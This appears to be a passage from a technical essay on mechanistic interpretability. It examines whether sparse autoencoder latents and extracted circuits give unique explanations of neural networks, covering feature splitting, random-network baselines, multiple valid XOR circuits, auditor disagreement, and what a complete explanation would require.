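Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. This is called *feature splitting*. All three SAEs were trained on the same model, so the number of San Francisco features we find in Claude depends partly on the SAE we use.

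The dictionary size at which a concept gets its own latent is fairly predictable. Templeton and colleagues checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached roughly one over the number of latents that ever fire. In the largest SAE, about 12 million latents fired. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents that fire.

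*Absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the activation on most French words points along a direction g, for "French", but on the word *bonjour* it is g + p, where p represents the greeting. If g and p are perpendicular and have length 1, the penalty for representing *bonjour* with two latents is 2. With a single latent that points along g + p, it is 1.41. Training can therefore lower the penalty by switching off the French latent at *bonjour* and using a *bonjour* latent to represent both g and p.

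The French latent then fires on French except for *bonjour*, an exception nobody would think to include in its label. A monitor using only this latent would miss the word. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect in 2024, found latents that seemed to detect a word's first letter but didn't fire on certain words starting with that letter.

### Two dictionaries for one network

If SAEs recovered a network's own list of features, dictionaries of different sizes should at least be consistent with each other. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

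"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports an experiment that moved latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. A second experiment tested whether latents could be broken down, by training a new SAE on the latent directions of an existing one. For an SAE with 49,152 latents on GPT-2 small, a new SAE with 2,304 latents, about four of them active for each original latent, explained about 55% of the variance in those directions. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

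So a larger dictionary adds information, but it also combines features that a smaller one contains. The breakdown leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and it doesn't prove that "scientist" is more basic to the model than "Einstein". Leask and colleagues suggest either finding other methods or choosing the SAE size that suits the task.

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random *seed*, which sets their starting values. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents across seeds. SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents.

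A figure like 30% depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three definitions. Two latents may have similar directions, they may fire on the same text, or removing them may change the model's output in the same way. For latents with activations h<sub>j</sub> and h<sub>k</sub>, the measure of firing together is

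$$\rho = \frac{\overline{h_j h_k}}{\sqrt{\overline{h_j^2}}\;\sqrt{\overline{h_k^2}}}$$

where a bar over a quantity means its average over the text. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two latents' directions puts no constraint on ρ. For example, when a latent splits, the two latents that replace it can point in the same direction but never fire together. If every red thing in the data is square, a "red" latent can always fire alongside a "square" latent even though their directions are perpendicular. Latents with perpendicular directions can also have similar effects on the output, because later layers may respond to both directions in the same way.

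Splitting also breaks any rule that matches latents one to one. If a latent splits perfectly into n equal parts, its ρ with each part is √(1/n), which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.30 for eleven. A researcher who required a ρ of at least 0.7 for a match would find two matches for the two-way split and none for the eleven-way split, even though the eleven parts together do exactly what the original did.

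Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat sameness as a matter of degree. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's *energy*, the average of its squared activation. An algorithm then moves all the energy from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between latents with a high ρ. They tried this on pairs of SAEs trained from different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small model that writes children's stories. In one pair, each SAE had a latent that fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total. The rest came from other latents in the first dictionary.

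They also found that dictionaries agree much better on strong latents than on weak ones. In three larger models, with two SAE sizes each, the strongest latents carried half of the energy but accounted for only 16–29% of the total cost of moving it. The weakest carried a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40% of the cost. This disagreement on weak latents is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a full inventory than for a researcher who studies a few prominent latents. The figures have no confidence intervals, and the largest of these models was small by current standards.

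### A shovel and a yellow shovel

Units can also be unstable within a single dictionary. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested the assumption that the latents active on a word are a list of its properties. If they are, putting "yellow" in front of "shovel" should add latents and leave the existing ones active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

They built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …". If S<sub>0</sub> is the set of latents active on the bare noun, and S<sub>k</sub> is the set active on the same noun after k adjectives, the fraction lost is

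$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

R<sub>k</sub> was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose as Bolik and colleagues added adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern. When they simulated activations by adding up known features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept their latents, so SAEs can behave as the assumption predicts when the data are sums of features.

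SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents at similar rates, so absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" latent might replace a "shovel" latent, probably isn't the main cause. In the middle layers, about 60% of the missing latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information rather than lost it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the model knows about shovels, but stronger evidence that the latents active on one word at one layer aren't a stable list of the word's properties.

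### The untrained network as a contrast

A claimed feature should at least distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. In 2009 a team of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The team had tested so many locations that some appeared to respond by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

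*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem that is worse in some respects. The paper's "dead salmon" is a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe could still use the model's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. Thomas Heap and colleagues had already found that some SAE latents in randomly initialized transformers looked interpretable.

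A random network still receives real text, and it generally turns different words into different activations. A probe trained on those activations can therefore learn that reviews containing "excellent" tend to be positive, even though the network is untrained.

The remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network. If B copies are analysed and r of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

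$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

With only 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper used 100 random copies in each of three experiments. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they were not significantly different from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third experiment used activations in Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. Its random copies kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer), and only the layers after them were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. Trained layers did significantly better than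 random ones.

These results are compatible with the early layers of BERT carrying information about parts of speech, since much of that information is in the words themselves and survives random processing. A layer can therefore carry more of this information than guessing would, without carrying more than random layers would pass on. The choice of random network also changes what the comparison tests. Randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the embeddings and randomizing the rest tests what the later layers added to them.

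*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. In the network with coloured shapes, the attributes and the objects might both beat a random network, and the test wouldn't show which to prefer. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. It also asks them to report the remaining error, the uncertainty and the random networks they compared against. If several explanations tie, they should report all of them.

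Once a researcher has fixed the questions, the candidates and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation is best, although several may tie. For the coloured shapes, if the only question is "What is the activation?", attributes and objects explain it equally well, but objects are the better explanation if the measure of error includes the sparsity penalty.

### Evidence that latents are meaningful

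Some of the best evidence that latents are not arbitrary comes from Scaling Monosemanticity, where Templeton and colleagues tested a few latents with near-misses that distinguish one label from another.

One latent fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which rules out a general typo detector. It fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It also fired on division by zero, which is not a typo, so the team settled on the broader label "errors in code".

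They then held the latent at three times its maximum value while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced an error message. When they gave the latent a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including one that did so only by calling another function. When they forced this latent on for a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the answer as 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

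In these cases the label explains both when the latent fires and what it does to the output. This evidence is much harder to dismiss as a dead-salmon artifact than a probe's accuracy is. The SAE learned only from text, yet several latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also fired on relevant images.

In a broader comparison, Claude 3 Opus wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents and 100 randomly chosen neurons, then predicted their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The latents also weren't simply copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the latent above 0.3.

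Templeton and colleagues picked the latents for their detailed tests partly because they were easy to interpret, so we can't infer from the successes how a typical latent would do. Labels also fitted strong activations better than weak ones. The team suspects the model has many features for different kinds of code error. The tests are good evidence that "errors in code" is a useful unit, but a set of narrower units might pass equally strict tests.

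### Larger units and different evidence

One response to unstable latents is to use larger units. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) report that subspaces can be stable where single latents are not. To see how this is possible, suppose an SAE trained with one seed learns two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE trained with another seed learns the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each latent in the first pair has an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each latent in the second, so neither has a close match. But both pairs span the same plane. Deleting that plane therefore has the same effect whichever SAE the researcher used, while the effect of deleting one latent depends on the SAE.

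Subspaces are more reproducible units, but someone still has to decide how large they should be. The whole activation space is perfectly stable across seeds but uninformative. If a plane contains both "French" and "italics", we can't tell from the plane which of them the model used.

Another response is to look at how the network uses its activations. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the one combination of them that gives the answer. The other nine independent directions are by-products of the calculation. An SAE trained only on the ten activations cannot determine which direction the next layer uses. *End-to-end SAEs* address this by training the dictionary to preserve the model's final output. *Transcoders* learn to predict an MLP's output from its input.

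Both methods help remove structure that the network contains but doesn't use. They don't settle the choice between attributes and objects, though. In the network with coloured shapes, both descriptions preserve the output exactly, and the objects are still sparser. A penalty on connections could favour the attributes instead, but the researcher would have to decide how heavily to penalize a connection relative to an active latent.

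A more radical approach decomposes the weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced by Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025, looks for individually simple components that add up to the network's weights. It also tries to minimize how many of them the network needs on any one input. Since the components have to add up to the original weights, they can't be made up merely to summarize the activations.

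It can still leave a choice. The layer after (c, s) copies both numbers, so its weights are the identity matrix, which we can split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first split has one component for colour and one for shape, and every picture needs both. In the second split, one component handles red squares and blue circles, and the other handles red circles and blue squares. Each picture needs only one component, because the other outputs zero. The components are equally simple in both splits (each matrix has rank 1), so the preference for fewer components per picture favours the second split, whose components match neither the attributes nor the four objects.

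The result changes with the data. Suppose some pictures show a patch of colour with no shape, or a colourless shape, so that either s or c is 0. On those pictures, the split into colour and shape needs one component and the other split needs two. If these pictures outnumber the coloured shapes, the split with fewer components overall is colour and shape instead, although the weights haven't changed.

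## Explaining a circuit: several algorithms fit one network

To explain a circuit, researchers must give an algorithm and identify which parts of the network carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues call these the *what* and the *where*, and divide the field's methods into two strategies according to which comes first.

In the *where-then-what* strategy, researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, then interpret its components to work out the algorithm. In the *what-then-where* strategy, they write down candidate algorithms first, then search the activations for anything that behaves like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Distributed alignment search, the method disputed in the "interpretability illusion" debate, uses this second strategy. Nobody has a systematic way to choose the candidates, so researchers usually propose a few by hand.

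Either strategy could produce more than one explanation. In statistics, a model is *identifiable* if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests.

### Three tests

The simplest example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", and outputs 1 if both conditions hold.

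*Circuit error* tests the where. If g is the full network, S is the circuit running alone and X is the set of test inputs, then

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

A circuit's error is the fraction of all inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. A circuit is perfect if its error is zero.

A *consistent mapping* tests the what. A mapping τ translates activations into the algorithm's values, for example by counting everything above a cut-off as 1. Let h be the activations that feed into neuron j, f<sub>j</sub> the network's calculation of that neuron, and a<sub>j</sub> the matching step of the algorithm. The mapping is consistent if

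$$\tau_j(f_j(h)) = a_j(\tau(h))$$

To check this, we test whether two values are equal for each input. We get the left one by running the network and then translating the result, and the right one by translating first and then running the algorithm.

*Interchange accuracy*, in full interchange intervention accuracy or IIA, tests both together by swapping values between runs. We choose a base input b and a source input s, run the algorithm on b, and give one intermediate variable k the value it has on s. We then do the same in the network, using the neurons that supposedly hold k. The score is the fraction of pairs on which the two outputs match:

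$$\text{IIA}_k = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X}\mathbf{1}[A_{k \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{k \leftarrow s}(b)]$$

Here A is the algorithm and N is the network. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (0, 0) and k is "A or B". The swap changes "A or B" from 1 to 0, so the algorithm's output falls from 1 to 0. The network passes on this pair if its output also becomes 0. XOR has four possible inputs, which make 16 base-source pairs, so researchers can test them all. For larger models, they sample pairs instead.

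### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 with zero error. They then searched each of these for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

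Only two candidate algorithms were tried for the what-then-where strategy, and both fitted. There were 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, not counting any mapping contained in a larger perfect one.

To avoid inflating these numbers, the team didn't count a reading as new if it only swapped the names 0 and 1. They also considered only readings that assign each gate to a single neuron, which leaves out any gate spread over several.

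They then repeated the search on many networks. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the counts fell as the number of logic gates the network had to compute rose from one to four, and didn't change significantly beyond that. A plausible reason is that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models are much wider than these networks and are trained on far more tasks, so the two effects would oppose each other, and the toy results don't show which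 would be stronger.

Poor training doesn't seem to explain why several algorithms fit one network. Networks trained to a much lower error still had many explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

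### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. Two of these interpretations conflict over a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer, which I'll call P and Q.

Both neurons have high activations when neither input is 1, intermediate ones when exactly one input is 1, and low ones when both are. A reading has to turn these levels into 0 and 1, and it can put the cut-off in either of two places:

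| Input (A, B) | Activation of P | P, first reading (cut-off −0.003) | P, second reading (cut-off 0.321) | Activation of Q | Q, first reading (cut-off 0.693) | Q, second reading (cut-off 0.230) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | high | 1 | 1 | high | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | intermediate | 1 | 0 | intermediate | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | low | 0 | 0 | low | 0 | 0 |

In the first reading, P means "not both" and Q means "neither". The second reading swaps these meanings. A neuron in the next layer, R, computes "if P then Q" in the first reading and "if Q then P" in the second. Either way, R is 0 when exactly one input is 1, and 1 otherwise. The output is "not R", which is XOR.

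The two readings give the same algorithm but assign its steps to different neurons. Both match every ordinary run, so the consistency test can't distinguish them, but they make incompatible predictions about an intervention. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and overwrite P with its activation from (0, 0). In the first reading, P was already 1, so nothing changes and the output should stay at 1. In the second, P and R both go from 0 to 1, and the output should drop to 0.

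Interchange accuracy uses this kind of swap, and the team's results for the same network favour the second reading. They tested 56 formulas for XOR. Four passed, with 12 minimal mappings in total, and all 12 put "both" or its negation in Q rather than P. This isn't quite conclusive, because the test used the whole network rather than the circuit alone.

The stricter test still left several explanations tied. "A or B" could be in P or in a neuron outside the circuit, and two of the four formulas included an extra step in the second hidden layer. The other two differ only in whether they use each step or its negation, so they give nearly the same account of the network. Counting every explanation therefore overstates the number of real alternatives, though more than one remains here.

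### Rivals and compatible answers

Two researchers can explain the same algorithm differently and both be right. The earlier algorithm that computes "A or B" and "not both" outputs 1 on (0, 1), and the explanation for this depends on the contrast. If the contrast is (0, 0), the explanation is "A or B", because that step is 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (0, 1), while "not both" is 1 on both inputs. If the contrast is (1, 1), the explanation is "not both", because that step is 0 on (1, 1) and 1 on (0, 1), while "A or B" is 1 on both.

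Explanations can also differ in scale. Hu and colleagues point out that accounts of individual features and accounts of circuits describe a network's computation at different scales and are compatible. Similarly, describing the heart as a pump is compatible with describing its muscle cells.

Neither case is a problem of identifiability. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two readings of P and Q meet this definition. When circuits from a language model differ, we have to check whether they also meet it.

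### Different circuits for the same copying task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for circuits repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to copy the target word next.

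The team varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh sets of prompts for each, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, starts with the whole model. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes.

In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search on new prompts. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37, only slightly below the 0.39 for circuits from the same band.

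To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the team started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the frequency band where they were found and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by about one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

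A null result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one to copy a word from the prompt and the other to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. They confirmed with separate tests that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, circuits for different rules overlapped little, and parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

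The team concludes that structural differences between circuits aren't enough to show that their mechanisms differ. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, 94–99% of the gain carried over between bands, which supported this conclusion. A lenient test can also conceal the variety. When the team kept every outgoing connection from each component in the shared core, instead of only those ACDC had selected, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

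These circuits may be different samples from one redundant copying mechanism, so they don't establish that the model contains several independent ones. The same may be true of Yavuz's disjoint neuron groups.

### Different settings, contradictory claims

Mahale (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which examines whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Two competent auditors with the same model and software should file compatible accounts.

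Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, varying seven choices, including the search objective, the replacement values, the score and the random seed. Every setting came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour lies in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves.

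Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Requiring the same score reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the layers of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the search produces more agreement than chance, but not enough for two auditors to reliably reach the same claim.

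The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. This alone wouldn't contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits also differed. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same examples right, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we'd expect by chance from the circuits' accuracies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

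### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about measurement, because more accurate circuits agree more often by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in models above 70 million parameters, compared with 60% for Mahale's. But their circuits were more accurate, averaging 88% to 96% depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples. At 96% accuracy, they will agree on 92%. The reported agreement is therefore close to what chance would produce, and doesn't show that these circuits succeed on the same examples any more than Mahale's do.

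Swapping activations in the full models gives better evidence for a single mechanism. In models with more than 70 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the activation at the last word with one from a prompt in another frequency band, and the output followed the new prompt at least 94% of the time. This supports the claim that the model handles rare and common words in the same way, whether or not two circuits extracted from it make the same mistakes.

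Mahale's circuits are also often much weaker candidate explanations. A third of them have only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits are right on only about half the examples. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for models above 70 million parameters all kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the band they came from. Two ten-connection circuits, one in early layers and one in late layers, could be fragments of a single mechanism. But the circuits' weakness can't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits that were right 95% of the time.

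The two studies differ most in what they held fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the method the same, while Mahale changed the replacement values and the score, which also changed the question being asked. Miller and colleagues had already argued, on the same GPT-2 task, that changing the replacement values changes the question. Some of Mahale's contradictory claims may therefore be compatible answers to different questions.

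That would do little to help a regulator who receives "early layers" from one auditor and "late layers" from another, with no mention of the settings. Mahale is still right on the practical point that the claim should include the settings. It is still unclear how much accurate circuits for one precisely stated question would differ. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia 160M.

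### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

The what-then-where strategy relies on *causal abstraction*, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that interventions have matching effects. This creates a more general difficulty, because which algorithms qualify depends on which translations we allow.

Researchers usually start with an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's activation into an equally long list of numbers. They assign some of these numbers to a variable in the algorithm, swap them between runs, and convert the result back into an activation. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, the variables have to be stored in separate neurons. If φ is linear, they can be stored along directions in activation space, and a non-linear φ allows almost any arrangement.

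Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on φ, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves it, on five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with strings of text |
| No lost information | Different inputs give different activations at every layer |
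| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output |
| Enough room | The network's neurons can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order |
| Correct behaviour | The network solves the task |

The proof covers swaps that use values from real inputs, which is the kind of test researchers run. It works roughly because, if every activation identifies its input, a complicated enough φ can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network output the same thing. Since φ itself is then computing the algorithm, we learn nothing from a perfect score about how the network computes its output.

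The theorem shows that such a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. In one of their experiments, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, accuracy for one algorithm stayed around 50% with every type of map they trained. They suspect their non-linear map was too small.

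Elsewhere, though, they learned such maps easily. They tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using an algorithm whose only intermediate step was to detect the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out examples, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task. But in the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

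Interchange accuracy can still be informative if we restrict the map and compare the trained network with a random one. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and we can't use the test to justify it. Linear maps will miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and lifting the restriction can lead us to find structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks, and they note that earlier researchers never settled the same question for probes.

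### Does an explanation have to be unique?

It may not matter that several explanations fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues, citing van Fraassen, consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network, even if other explanations would do as well. If all the remaining explanations predict the same results for everything an engineer plans to do, she can use whichever is most convenient.

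This is true for some of her plans but not others. The readings of P and Q are interchangeable if she only wants to predict XOR, but they predict opposite outputs on the same input if she overwrites P. Before she relies on them for that intervention, she needs the surviving explanations to agree about its effect, and she can't check this with ordinary runs alone. She may do better to try the intervention than to gather more evidence from such runs.

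Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity picked out a single explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. The readings of P and Q use the same neurons and the same formula, so they are equally simple. Which explanation is simplest also depends on the vocabulary. If XOR counts as a basic gate, the shortest formula for the network is just "XOR", which doesn't explain how the network computes it. In the previous section, a similar choice of what to count decided between an explanation in terms of colours and shapes and one in terms of whole objects.

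Finding the simplest circuit is hard. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example is enough to show that a small circuit suffices, but showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller one. Mahale's graph of GPT-2 small has about 4 × 10<sup>38</sup> sets of ten connections.

Stricter tests are more promising, since swapping activations seems to separate the readings of P and Q. Méloux and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give causal grounds for leaving out any component. They also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria instead of one. These demands are hard to meet for language models, where most explanations are only approximately true. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that partial explanations are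 difficult to reason about under causal abstraction because it requires exact equivalence, and proposes measuring distances between computations instead. But competing explanations may again pass a test that tolerates some error, and somebody has to decide how much error to tolerate.

Some rival explanations may agree on every possible test. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An engineer can ignore the difference between such explanations, just as she can ignore the difference between "even" and "ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8". She should worry about explanations that agree only on the tests run so far.

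## What a complete interpretation would have to contain

A complete interpretation would leave no untested cases to worry about, but "complete" can mean at least four things: a full record of the computation, an explanation of all behaviour, an answer to every contrastive question, or an account of everything within a stated scope.

### The record that always exists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that every network has a *straightforward explanation*. This is a record of every arithmetic step the network f takes from an input x to its output y, and it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. For GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, the record would contain roughly a quarter of a billion operations per token. It omits nothing, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation, because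 it is neither concise nor illuminating.

The record also covers only one run. For a French sentence, it gives the French unit's value at each token, but not the value the unit would have had on a Spanish translation. Finding that value requires running the network again. The weights determine every possible run, so they are complete in a stronger sense, but they are no easier to understand.

Philosophers had already described this situation for ordinary events. In 1981, Railton proposed the idea of an *ideal explanatory text*, which sets out all of an event's causes and the laws that connect them, in as much detail as anyone could want. Nobody writes such texts, but an actual explanation gives some information about the ideal one. David Lewis similarly held in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This information doesn't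 have to name a cause. For example, a researcher who shows that the punctuation in a prompt had no influence on the output has explained the output a little, because she has ruled out some of its possible causal histories.

On both views, a complete explanation exists in principle, and any explanation people actually give is an excerpt from it. A contrast helps us choose the excerpt. The causal history of a car crash goes back indefinitely and is mostly lost, but the history of a network's output, starting from the prompt and the weights, fits in a file. Unless interpretability researchers also want to know how training produced the weights, they already have something close to the ideal text, but they lack a good way of choosing excerpts from it.

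So a complete description of a network does exist. The argument from contrasts supports only the claim that an excerpt short enough to read will lack some of the answers found in the full description.

### Every behaviour and every question

An account explains all of a network's behaviour if someone can use it to predict the network's output on every input. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider this ability necessary for interpretability, though not sufficient. They note that checking it directly requires a table with a row for every input. For black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, the table would need 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer checking a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years.

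One suggestion is to look for a summary of the input that keeps everything the output depends on. If a network's output depends only on how many of an image's 100 pixels are black, there are 101 cases to check. But somebody first has to show that the output depends on nothing else. That requires an argument from the weights, because testing images one by one would mean going back to a table of every possible image and its output.

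Answering every contrastive question is a larger task. The 2<sup>100</sup> images form about 10<sup>60</sup> pairs, and for each pair we can ask why the network gave one output for the first image and a different output for the second. Interventions add many more questions. Nobody could write out all the answers, but anyone who has the weights can find a particular answer by running the network.

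Even the weights aren't enough to answer some contrastive questions. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) considers a classifier that rates how attractive a face is. Suppose the classifier uses both a woman's smile and her high cheekbones, and smiling makes high cheekbones more likely. To work out whether it would have given her the same rating if she hadn't been smiling, we need to know whether her cheekbones would have been high without the smile.

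To adapt their example, suppose 60% of smiling people have high cheekbones and 30% of other people do. If whether someone has high cheekbones when smiling is independent of whether they have them when not smiling, a smiling woman with high cheekbones would have a 30% chance of having them without the smile. But if everyone who has high cheekbones when not smiling also has them when smiling, her chance is 50%. The data fit both possibilities equally well.

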